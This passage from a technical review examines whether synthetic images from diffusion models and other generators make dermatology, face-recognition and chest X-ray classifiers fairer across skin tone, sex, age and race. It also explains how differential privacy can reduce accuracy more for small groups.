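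### Balanced training sets that miss cancers

A developer can also generate a fully balanced dataset. Munia and Imran (2025), in *DermDiff*, fine-tuned a latent diffusion model on the roughly 4,500 photographs of tumours in Fitzpatrick17k and generated 60,000 images. There were 10,000 benign and 10,000 malignant lesions for each of three skin-tone groups. They trained one classifier on real and synthetic images together and compared it with classifiers trained on Fitzpatrick17k or on the ISIC archive alone. The results on DDI were:

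| Training data | Accuracy, types I–II | III–IV | V–VI | AUROC, types I–II | III–IV | V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | 63% | 61% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ISIC | 76% | 69% | 76% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Real and synthetic | 71% | 77% | 68% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The ISIC classifier is the most accurate classifier on dark skin, but its accuracies almost exactly match those from labeling every lesion benign. Its F1 scores of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.43 also match, if F1 was averaged over benign and malignant lesions.

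AUROC gives a more useful comparison. Adding synthetic images to Fitzpatrick17k raised it for all three groups, including from 0.51 to 0.58 on dark skin. The gap between the best and worst group stayed at 0.20 because medium skin gained just as much. DDI has so few cancers on dark skin that each AUROC for that group has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gain of 0.07 could be partly or wholly due to chance. Daneshjou and colleagues raised DeepDerm's AUROC on dark skin to 0.74 with a few hundred real photographs, although those photographs came from the same clinics as the test images.

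The synthetic images did not help in every case. On light-skin images in a test set from the ISIC archive, the classifier trained on real and synthetic images did worse than the one trained on Fitzpatrick17k, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.71.

A second system from the same researchers shows that accuracy can be misleading. In *Class-N-Diff*, Munia and Imran (2025) trained a generator and a classifier together on 57,882 dermoscopic images, so that the classifier learned from real images and from the generator's reconstructions of them. One version was 74.9% accurate on types V–VI in DDI, compared with 71.5% for a classifier trained separately. However, it detected only three of the 48 cancers (6.2%), while the separately trained classifier detected five (10.4%). On light skin, it detected none of the 49 cancers, and the separately trained classifier detected four.

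At the cut-off Munia and Imran used, the classifier was of no use to patients with cancer, whatever their skin tone. Its higher accuracy on dark skin still seems to support their description of the system as enabling fairer diagnosis. AUROC on dark skin also rose, from 0.56 to 0.61, so the classifier ranked those images better and might have detected more cancers at a lower cut-off.

### Dark-skin labels computed from pixels

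The ISIC archive does not record skin type, so anyone adding dark-skin images to it must first decide which images already show dark skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, a study from February 2026, computed ITA for 17,728 ISIC images and assigned 1,407 of them to types V–VI. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on those images with LoRA and generated 808 more.

The computed labels look wrong. They give 9,761 images of type III, 1,639 of type IV, 55 of type V and 1,352 of type VI. For melanoma, the counts are 426 for type IV, 8 for type V and 215 for type VI. An archive of mostly light-skinned patients probably wouldn't have 25 times as many images of the darkest type as of the one next to it, though it might have few of both. The ITA band for type V is also 40 degrees wide, so images should easily fall within it.

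A possible explanation is that the ITA formula divides by b*, which is negative for bluish colours. For example, a light patch of skin with a slight violet cast might have L* = 70 and b* = −4. The ratio (L* − 50)/b* is then −5 and ITA is about −79°, which is type VI under the study's thresholds. The same patch would count as type V only if b* were below about −35, a strong blue. Light images with a bluish cast are therefore labelled type VI rather than type V.

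The study's method of finding skin would not exclude such images, because it accepts pixels bluer than neutral grey. It also does not remove the lesion, so a large dark mole can lower the average lightness. That error alone would also put many images in type V, so it does not explain the missing images. Checking the b* values of the 1,352 images would settle the question.

If the explanation is right, many of the pictures used to train the generator on dark skin actually show light skin in odd lighting. ITA can also misclassify dark skin as lighter. When Munia and Imran used it to sort the DDI photographs, it correctly classified 89% of the light-skin images but only 18% of the dark-skin ones.

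The classification results have separate problems. The classifiers had to distinguish melanomas from other lesions. (In the text, the melanoma category also includes ordinary moles, but the table of counts lists only melanomas, which better fits the category's 18% share of the images.) With the synthetic images added, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.1%, while AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. However, the researchers tested the classifier trained without synthetic images on real images, and the other on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. They call the result a feasibility check.

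The mixture alone cannot explain the rise in accuracy, because only about 4% of the images were synthetic and a perfect score on them would have added less than one point. AUROC fell, so the second classifier was worse at ranking the images it was tested on. Its higher accuracy may come from a better-placed cut-off or from differences between two single training runs. There are no results by skin tone.

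The study's better evidence concerns segmentation, the task of outlining a lesion, which the researchers tested only on real images. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose from 0.82 to 0.85. This suggests that the synthetic images contained realistic lesion borders, but again it doesn't show which groups benefited.

### Alternatives that need no generator

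The Google team compared synthetic images with simpler methods in its dermatology experiments on fairness between the sexes. Repeating images from the scarce group slightly narrowed the gap and improved the detection of high-risk conditions. Combining several kinds of standard transformation, such as rotations and colour changes, also improved detection but made the classifier less fair. Synthetic images did better than either method on the Australian photographs. On the American photographs, synthetic images improved detection without making the classifier less fair.

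Developers can also combine these methods with synthetic images. In the 2023 study by Sagers and colleagues, synthetic images improved accuracy in small training sets whether or not the team also used flips, crops and lighting changes. The earlier version of *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* tested giving real images more weight when their group was scarce for that diagnosis. This weighting raised overall accuracy and narrowed the gap between the sexes when used with a full set of synthetic images. Leaving out synthetic images of the most common conditions usually helped more than the weighting did. Doing both narrowed the gap in most cases but reduced overall accuracy on the Australian photographs.

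A different approach is to train the classifier to ignore skin tone. Mexia Diaz and colleagues tested a method in which a second network predicts skin tone from the classifier's representation of an image. They trained the classifier to identify the disease while making skin tone hard to predict. Their system, LesionTABE, combines this method with LesionCLIP, a model already trained on 438,000 pairs of skin images and descriptions. They trained LesionTABE on Fitzpatrick17k and tested it on other datasets.

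EOM rose from 0.42 with a standard classifier to 0.56 for cancer detection on PAD-UFES-20, and PQD rose from 0.64 to 0.80 for telling eczema from psoriasis on SCIN. Balanced accuracy also improved, by a relative 5% and 8%, so the system did not become fairer by making predictions worse for the groups already served best. Some of the improvement came from the better starting model, LesionCLIP, which gave an EOM of 0.47 and a PQD of 0.71 without any attempt to hide skin tone.

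These results are no more reliable than those for synthetic images. The PAD-UFES-20 test set had few cancers on skin types V–VI and only three benign lesions, so changing the prediction for one benign lesion would move the group's rate for benign lesions by 33 percentage points. EOM is especially sensitive to such changes. On held-out images from Fitzpatrick17k, LesionTABE had a lower PQD than the standard classifier for eczema and psoriasis (0.59 and 0.73), but results varied widely between data splits.

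A classifier that is fair on one dataset may not be fair on another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined classifiers that use demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere. Studies of synthetic images also need to test on outside data, and few have done so with enough dark-skin images.

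### More images or more training

A classifier usually trains for a set number of passes through its data. If a developer adds ten synthetic images for every photograph, each pass becomes 11 times as long, and the classifier gets up to 11 times as many updates to its weights. In 2023, Sagers and colleagues allowed up to 30 passes and stopped earlier if accuracy on a separate set of images stopped improving, which limits the advantage of extra updates but doesn't remove it. A fairer comparison would repeat or transform the real photographs until both training sets were the same size. Sagers and colleagues duplicated photographs in this way when they made one disease artificially rare, but not when they tested skin tone.

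Munia and Imran trained for 30 passes over Fitzpatrick17k and four over their other training sets. Even so, the classifier trained with 60,000 synthetic images processed about twice as many images in total as the one trained on Fitzpatrick17k alone, or more if its real images included the ISIC archive. In the February 2026 study, the synthetic images enlarged the dataset by less than 5%, so extra training cannot have had much effect.

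Of these studies, only Google's used the same number of training steps and images per step for every method, so its gains cannot come from training the classifier for longer. They could still come from the unlabelled photographs, which only the generator was trained on. Classifiers can also learn from unlabelled images directly, for instance by being trained to recognise two altered copies of the same picture before they are trained on diagnoses. The study did not include a classifier pretrained in this way on the same photographs, so it remains unclear whether the generator was needed to benefit from them.

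## Results for faces and medical scans

In dermatology, adding synthetic images often raised accuracy on dark skin, but most of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Datasets of faces and chest X-rays are much larger, so experiments on them can detect smaller changes. These experiments mostly compare people by sex, age or race instead of skin tone, and some of the tasks, such as spotting a smile, are much easier than diagnosing a rash.

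### Three collections of faces

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, including "smiling", "male" and "young". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) rechecked at least 500 images for each value of 12 attributes. It judged 43.4% of the "bald" labels and 57.4% of the "goatee" labels to be wrong, but fewer than 1% of the labels marking either attribute as absent. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) shows similar inconsistencies for hats, beards and eyeglasses. An apparent accuracy gap on CelebA can therefore come from label errors, and the risk depends on the attribute.

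FairFace is a set of face photographs labeled by race, sex and age. Researchers use it to test classifiers and private generators, and they use a classifier trained on it to label other photographs. That classifier has seven racial categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. It infers a person's category from appearance, which does not determine the category they belong to.

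Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) tests face matching, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. It has about 80,000 images of 12,000 people in four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. There is no separate group for Latino or Middle Eastern people, and each group can cover a wide range of skin tones.

### Correcting a biased smile detector

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Fair*, used synthetic faces to correct a smile classifier that had learned to treat a person's sex as a clue to whether they were smiling. They had trained it on 20,000 CelebA photographs, 90% of which showed smiling women or unsmiling men. On real test photographs, it was right about 98.5% of unsmiling men but only 71.5% of smiling men.

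The team then used Stable Diffusion to generate faces in which men and women smiled equally often. This removes the link between sex and smiling from the training data, as intended. But the generated images also differ from photographs in quality, realism and setting, and a classifier that adapts to the synthetic style may do worse on real faces.

AIM-Fair tries to get the first change without the second by updating only some of the classifier's weights. It selects them using gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change in a weight that would reduce the error fastest. The method works as follows:

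1. Calculate the average gradient for each block of weights on three datasets: the biased photographs (R), synthetic faces with the same bias (S1), and balanced synthetic faces (S2).
2. Calculate each block's sensitivity to style, |g_R − g_S1|. These two datasets have the same bias, so the difference comes mainly from image style.
3. Calculate each block's sensitivity to bias, |g_S1 − g_S2|. These two datasets have the same style, so the difference comes mainly from the bias.
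4. Select the blocks that rank low on sensitivity to style and high on sensitivity to bias.
5. Fine-tune only those blocks on the balanced synthetic faces.

In the best version, each ranking kept about 88% of the blocks, so most of the classifier could still change. The results below are averages of ten training runs. The four groups are smiling and unsmiling men and women.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between women and men on smiling faces |
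|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 89.7% | 71.5% | 23.8 points |
| Synthetic faces only | 86.0% | 78.5% | 7.9 points |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 89.8% | 73.7% | 22.0 points |
| Real, then synthetic, updating all weights | 88.8% | 82.7% | 6.8 points |
| Real, then synthetic, updating selected weights | 89.0% | 84.2% | 6.1 points |

Most of the improvement came from training on the two kinds of image in sequence. Selecting the weights added 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy. Accuracy rose by almost 13 points on smiling men and almost 5 on unsmiling women, but fell by 7 on unsmiling men and 5 on smiling women. The classifier had scored well on the last two groups partly by guessing from their sex, so these drops are not simply levelling down.

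The selection step also depends on S1 being about as biased as the real data. When Zhao and colleagues made S1 less biased, worst-group accuracy was still higher than when all the weights were updated, but the gap between women and men was wider, at 7.3 to 8.8 points.

Variety in the synthetic faces mattered more than the choice of weights. Training only on synthetic faces made from one plain prompt per group gave a worst-group accuracy of 43%. Using 50 detailed prompts written by GPT-4 raised it to 72%, and varying the head position raised it to 79%.

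The method worked less well on other tasks. When the classifier had to judge whether a person was young, and the training data linked youth with sex, worst-group accuracy rose only from 42% to 55%. On UTKFace, another collection of faces, the classifier had to identify a person's sex after training on data that linked sex with being white. Worst-group accuracy was 79.6% with real photographs alone, 82.1% with a mixture and 84.3% with AIM-Fair. The mixture had the highest overall accuracy, at 90.3% against 88.3% for AIM-Fair, so the better choice depends on how much a developer prioritizes the worst-off group.

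These results do not transfer directly to dermatology. A general image generator was trained on many images of smiling men, and a smile looks much the same on a man as on a woman, so the generator could supply the combinations that were scarce in the classifier's training set. It probably could not do the same for a rare rash on dark skin.

### Matching faces across four groups

A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are similar enough. Training one requires several varied photographs per person, for thousands of people. Developers have scraped most large collections from the web without asking the people shown, which is a major reason for interest in synthetic faces. A generator has to produce images of made-up people who look different from one another, then vary the pose and lighting for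 each person without making them look like someone else.

*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 synthetic datasets and collected RFW results for 12 of them. The table shows results for five of those 12 and for three real datasets.

| Training set | Kind | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Real | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 1.3 points |
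| WebFace4M | Real | 97.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 1.9 points |
| VariFace | Synthetic | 93.6% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 4.1 points |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 7.9 points |
| Vec2Face | Synthetic | 84.2% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 6.1 points |
| DCFace | Synthetic | 80.7% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 8.8 points |
| Digi2Real | Synthetic | 80.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 81.4% | 5.4 points |
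| ExFaceGAN | Synthetic | 55.6% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 9.0 points |

Every training set, real or synthetic, gave its best results on Caucasian faces. Eleven of the 12 synthetic sets did worse than all three real sets for every group. Ten of the 12 did worst on African faces, whereas the real sets did worst on Asian faces. Vec2Face and Digi2Real had smaller accuracy gaps than CASIA-WebFace but were less accurate for all four groups.

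*VariFace* (2024) reports an exception. Training on its synthetic faces gave higher accuracy than training on CASIA-WebFace, by about 5 points on African and Asian faces, 4 on Indian faces and 2 on Caucasian faces, which narrowed the gap between groups. Its two-stage diffusion method first generates a demographically balanced set of people, then makes varied images of each one. The method also refines the demographic labels in its training data and increases the variety among the generated people.

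Part of VariFace's lead may come from its size. Borsukiewicz and colleagues do not state how many images were used for the RFW result. On five standard face-matching tests, 500,000 VariFace images gave an average accuracy of 94.1% and six million gave 95.7%, compared with 94.7% from CASIA-WebFace's 494,000 photographs. The two larger real sets, each with millions of photographs, still beat VariFace for every group on RFW. VariFace is not public, so outside researchers cannot check how much of the gain came from balance and how much from size.

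In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tried to balance race, sex and age more directly. Their generator produces a list of numbers representing an invented person with the requested traits, and a second model turns the list into a face. They trained the generator on about 50,000 real faces labelled by the FairFace classifier. Invented people who were too similar to each other appeared mainly in combinations of traits that were rare among the real faces, so requesting equal numbers from each group did not produce equal variety. Removing lookalikes and flawed images also made the ages less balanced.

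For the fairness test, the team set each model's cut-off so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs showing different people. They then calculated

ratio for group g = share of true matches missed in group g / share of true matches missed overall

A ratio of 1 means the group does no worse than average. Over five standard tests, the ratio for the worst-served racial group averaged 1.10 with SynthFaces, 1.28 with HyperFace (another synthetic set), and 1.53 with Vec2Face. But average accuracy was only 76.4% with SynthFaces, compared with 88.4% with HyperFace and 93.5% with Vec2Face. Losing 17 points relative to Vec2Face is a large sacrifice for a more even distribution of errors, and accuracy was probably lower for every group.

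The ratio also makes weak models look fair. If a model misses 90% of true matches overall, no group's ratio can exceed 1.11, because no group can miss more than 100%. The SynthFaces results fit this pattern. Across the five tests, the ratio rose with accuracy, from 1.003 at 67.9% accuracy to 1.197 at 91.3%. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to an early stage of training. The three models also differed in network design and amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

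Higher average accuracy does not necessarily reduce group differences either. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) used "synthetic" to mean real photographs shrunk and enlarged again to imitate faces captured from far away, rather than images of invented people. Training on faces shrunk to 56 pixels across raised the retrieval score for identifying real low-resolution faces from 52.6 to 54.7 out of 100. Training on faces shrunk to 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially degraded test images but lowered the score on real ones to 49.3.

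On full-size RFW photographs, the model trained only on sharp faces wrongly matched 0.74% of the 3,000 pairs showing different African people (about 22 pairs). The rate was 1.10% (about 33) after training at 56 pixels and 1.37% (about 41) after training at 28. For the 3,000 equivalent Caucasian pairs, it fell from 0.07% (about two) to 0.03% (about one) and then to zero. On blurred versions of the photographs, inequality between the four groups' rates rose in some tests and fell in others. The comparison covers only false matches, so missed true matches may have decreased where false matches increased.

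### Synthetic pretraining on chest X-rays

The largest test of synthetic pretraining used chest X-rays. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) created a generator called RoentGen-v2 by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on about 67,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, an archive from a Boston hospital. Each training prompt gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary.

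For every summary in the training set, the team requested eight X-rays, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They kept the age within five years of the original patient's. Each combination therefore had the same number of requests for each disease, which removed most of the link between disease and race or sex.

Three classifiers then checked whether each image matched the requested age, race and sex. The team retried failed images up to three times and discarded those that still failed, which left 565,154 images. Nearly all the discarded images were X-rays of Asian patients. About 37% of those requests failed, compared with less than 0.2% for each of the other groups. Asian patients also had the fewest X-rays in the real training data, with 2,452. But Hispanic patients had only 5,521, and almost none of the requests for them failed, so scarcity may not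 be the whole explanation. The classifier that checked race may have been worse at recognising Asian patients.

The team compared four ways of training a disease classifier: on real X-rays alone, synthetic X-rays alone, a mixture of the two, and synthetic X-rays followed by real ones. They tested on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five sources. The table gives the average AUROC over eight labels (seven diseases and "no finding").

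| Training | MIMIC (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) | NIH (Maryland) | PadChest (Spain) | VinDr (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Synthetic, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Mixing helped on three of the four outside datasets but not on X-rays from the Boston hospital. Pretraining improved results on all five. Its average gain over real data alone was 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for mixing. The test sets are large enough that the gain from pretraining is unlikely to be due to chance.

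A pretrained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays in the second stage to match one trained on the full real set. But RoentGen-v2 had already been trained on all 67,000, so a hospital with 10,000 X-rays would need a generator or synthetic dataset from an institution with more data to get the same result.

Pretraining also helped nearly every subgroup. In MIMIC, AUROC rose for seven of the eight combinations of sex and race, with no significant change for Asian women. In CheXpert, it rose for all eight. It also rose for every combination of sex and age in the four datasets that recorded them. This evidence is much stronger than that from any of the skin studies, though it concerns different traits and a different kind of image.

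The gap between groups changed less consistently. In MIMIC, the difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race was 0.149 both with and without pretraining. For combinations of sex and age, the gap narrowed in three datasets but widened in PadChest, from 0.295 to 0.315. All eight PadChest groups still benefited, so the gap alone would again be a misleading measure of the method.

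Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis (sick patients labelled "no finding"). In MIMIC, the gap between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race fell from 0.260 (95% confidence interval 0.213 to 0.307) to 0.210 (0.180 to 0.241). If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the fall would run from just below zero to about 0.11. Both classifiers were tested on the same patients, so a paired comparison might give a narrower range.

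The evidence is clearer for sex and age. After pretraining, the gap in underdiagnosis rates between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 43.4 to 34.6 percentage points in CheXpert and from 60.3 to 49.0 in PadChest. The confidence intervals did not overlap in either case, but the remaining gaps are still large.

Automatic disease labels and the choice of cut-off again make these figures harder to interpret. The team chose the cut-off by the same rule for every classifier, but a classifier that predicts "no finding" less often overall can have a smaller gap without telling sick and healthy patients apart any better.

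In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the CheXpert archive's table of diagnoses into short captions and adapted Stable Diffusion with rank-4 LoRA, training about 2.4 million weights instead of 860 million. They then generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each of 14 labels. They report better classification, smaller differences between demographic groups, and more attention to the parts of the image that show disease.

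Only about 10% of those synthetic X-rays had demographic information attached, so balancing patients by race, sex and age is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Equalising the number of images per disease may also have helped, since a classifier with more examples of a rare disease can rely less on clues such as a patient's age. The RoentGen-v2 results are also consistent with gains that don't depend on precise demographic balance. Its synthetic patients kept roughly their original ages, so any link between age and disease remained, yet the underdiagnosis gaps by age still shrank.

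### Why the order of training may matter

Simple mixing did little for CelebA's worst-served group and was less effective than pretraining on chest X-rays. One possible reason is that mixed training minimises an average error over all the images. In the largest RoentGen-v2 mixture, about nine in ten images were synthetic, so the classifier was minimising roughly

0.1 × error on real X-rays + 0.9 × error on synthetic X-rays

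A classifier trained on real and synthetic images together could reduce its average error by learning details that help only on synthetic images, such as faults the generator makes repeatedly. Pretraining avoids having to minimise error on both kinds of image at once. The first stage can teach the classifier broad features of lungs, hearts and disease from many varied examples. The second stage starts from those features and minimises error on real X-rays alone, so it can correct whatever does not carry over.

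The CelebA experiment points to another problem with mixing real and synthetic images. A classifier can learn to tell them apart by their style, then keep using sex as a clue for smiling in real photographs while ignoring it in synthetic ones. When Zhao and colleagues also tried adding synthetic faces to balance the real training set, worst-group accuracy was still only 75%. If most of the smiling men in such a set are synthetic, the classifier gets little training on real ones. Dermatology developers who fill out a scarce group with synthetic images could face the same problem.

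AIM-Fair trains on real photographs first and then on balanced synthetic faces, to remove a bias learned from the photographs. RoentGen-v2 trains on synthetic X-rays first and then on real ones, which gives the best AUROC but may restore some of the bias in the archive. For combinations of sex and age, the classifiers trained only on synthetic X-rays had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps, followed by those trained on a mixture of synthetic and real X-rays, those pretrained on synthetic X-rays, and those trained only on real ones.

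The RoentGen-v2 experiment does not isolate the effect of order, however. The pretrained classifier started with random weights, while the other three started with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The pretrained classifier also went through two rounds of training instead of one. A fairer test would give every classifier the same starting weights and the same number of updates. It would also include a classifier pretrained on real X-rays from another hospital, to show whether the first stage needs synthetic images or just more chest X-rays.

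## Why formal privacy guarantees can cost small groups more

The experiments described so far did not limit how much a generator could learn from one person's picture. A hospital that publishes synthetic images instead of its photographs may want such a limit. Differential privacy (DP) provides one by adding random noise while a program processes the data. The noise is as large for a group of 50 people as for a group of 5,000, so it usually obscures more of the information about the smaller group.

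### The definition

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This allowance is often 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. The formal guarantee is therefore weak at ε = 10, although actual attacks may achieve much less than it allows.

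Differential privacy limits what someone can learn from a person's presence in the data, but it does not stop people from drawing general conclusions. If synthetic records show that a rash is common among cleaners, an employer can suspect it in a cleaner who was never in the dataset. The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If each record is one photograph, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a patient with five photographs has a guarantee of only ε = 5.

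Every computation on the private data uses up part of a total called the privacy budget. Two computations at ε = 1 can together use as much as ε = 2. Computations on separate groups of people don't add up in this way, because each person's record is used in only one of them.

### Noise on a count

The simplest private release is a count, such as the number of patients with very dark skin. One person can change it by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x drawn with probability density

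(ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

Shifting this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, which is 2.8% of a group of 50 but 0.03% of a group of 5,000.

The 2.8% error is for a single count, but a generator needs many. If it needs the number of patients with each of ten diseases, the counts average five in the group of 50, and the noise is 28% of that average. In the group of 5,000, it is 0.28%. If the generator needs 20 such tables about the same patients and divides the privacy budget equally among them, the noise in each count rises to about 28, which is more than five times the average count in the small group but only 6% of the average in the large one.

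### How clipping and noise weaken a scarce group's signal

Training a neural network does not involve simple counts, so developers usually make it private with DP-SGD, which limits the effect of each training image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set out the method as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training images.
2. Calculate a separate gradient, g, for each image.
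3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit S shrinks to length S, which means multiplying g by min(1, S/‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σ to the total for every weight, and divide by the batch size.
5. Adjust the weights accordingly, record the privacy cost and repeat.

Clipping limits each image's gradient to length S, so no image can change the sum of the gradients by more than S, and noise proportional to S can hide that change. But images from a scarce group often have long gradients because the model still gets them wrong, and clipping shortens long gradients the most.

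Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. By the end of private training, the average gradient had a length of about 11 for the common digits and 110 for the 8s. If the gradients of single images differed in the same proportion, clipping with S set to 1 would have reduced an 8's influence from ten times that of another digit to the same level.

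The noise then affects the 8s more because there are few of them. A batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. After clipping, the 8s together can contribute at most two or three units in any direction, while a common digit can contribute up to 28. The noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases.

With ordinary training, the model recognised 97% of the 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered this to 93%, and the two together lowered it to 77%, at ε = 6.2. Accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the 8s' long gradients can overcome the noise when unclipped, and that the model can still learn from clipped gradients when there is no noise. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

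They also trained a model to identify the sex of people in photographs, using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The two sets of faces came from different collections, so differences between the photographs may have contributed. A further test avoided this problem by using 60,000 faces from a single collection, with the task of judging age. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller of 72 groups defined by age, sex and skin colour, and groups with low accuracy before DP generally lost the most. Scarcity was not the only factor, since in a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model still recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly scarce.

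Private training could greatly reduce accuracy on medical data, which has many unusual cases. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) reported a severe loss of accuracy on hospital records, which grew with the proportion of rare cases, and concluded that private training methods were not ready for off-the-shelf use in health care. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reported better results, with private classifiers at ε = 8 coming close to the best non-private ones. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers first trained on public images such as ImageNet and used the private chest X-rays only for fine-tuning. This helps because a model that already recognises shapes and textures has less to learn from the noisy gradients. The researchers also found that privacy does not necessarily widen the gaps between groups.

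### How the guarantee passes to synthetic data

A hospital that trains its generator with differential privacy (DP) does not need to add more noise to the images. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, explain this with the post-processing property. If an algorithm satisfies DP, then applying any procedure to its output without using the original data gives a result that satisfies DP with the same ε. The generator can therefore produce any number of images, and outsiders can train any classifier on them, without weakening the guarantee.

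The rule no longer applies if the hospital uses its private photographs again, for example to discard synthetic images that don't resemble them closely enough. That step counts against the privacy budget.

Post-processing also cannot restore what the noise has hidden, because later steps use only the noisy result. Those steps can still change how a classifier's errors are distributed across groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested standard fairness methods on classifiers trained on private synthetic tables and found that they partly reversed the unfairness DP had caused. Adjusting the classifier's predictions after training generally gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Weighting records differently before training also narrowed the gaps but often made the classifier less accurate.

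### Larger groups in the synthetic data, but not better accuracy

*Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2021), an early study of private synthetic data and fairness, included images. According to *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022), the study found that classifiers trained on private synthetic images could lose a lot of accuracy and that the majority group gained influence over them, but measures of unfairness between groups did not get worse. This is limited reassurance, because a classifier that does badly for every group can easily have a small gap between groups. Ganev and colleagues also point out that the study used one generator and looked only at balanced synthetic data, which leaves out the effect of a group's size.

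Ganev and colleagues varied group size directly, reducing one sex to as little as 1% of the records in two tables of personal records, one from a US census and one from Texas hospitals. They used three private generators on these tables. For tests with more than two categories, they also used a table of purchases and the MNIST digits.

PrivBayes, which estimates a table's columns from noisy counts, made small groups larger relative to big ones. A likely reason is that it replaces negative counts with zero. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, a true count of 0 becomes 5 on average after this replacement, a true count of 5 becomes about 8, and a count of 500 stays at 500. When PrivBayes turns the counts into proportions, the small groups' shares rise and the large groups' shares fall. The extra members come from the noise, so they contain no information about real people in those groups.

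PATE-GAN had the opposite effect. Stronger privacy usually made the small groups even smaller. PATE-GAN divides the real data among several "teacher" models, which vote on whether each generated record looks real. Another model learns from noisy versions of the votes and trains the generator. When Ganev and colleagues cut the number of 8s in MNIST to a tenth, PATE-GAN generated no 8s, even without added noise. DP-WGAN, a GAN trained with DP-SGD, gave mixed results.

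Whether a small group grew or shrank in the synthetic data, classifiers trained on that data lost more accuracy on it than on the majority. Counting the dark-skin images in a private synthetic dataset would therefore not show how useful they are. Classifiers trained on PrivBayes data behaved much like classifiers trained privately on the real records, for which Ganev and colleagues describe how group size and ε interact. In the census table, women lost more accuracy than men at the following levels of ε:

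| Women's share of the records | Women lost more at |
|---|---|
| 50% | ε ≤ 0.1 |
| 10% or 25% | ε ≤ 1 |
| 5% | ε ≤ 10 |
| 1% | ε ≤ 100 |

Classifier accuracy can also fall for a group because it resembles a scarce one. When the number of 8s was cut to a quarter, a classifier trained on PATE-GAN's images became worse at recognising 2s, 5s and 9s, which look somewhat like 8s.

The choice of generator mattered more than ε in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* by Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022). They tried four generators on two tables of incomes and one of criminal defendants, making ten synthetic datasets for each table and generator at each whole-number ε from 1 to 8. They measured how far the classifiers' true- and false-positive rates differed between groups.

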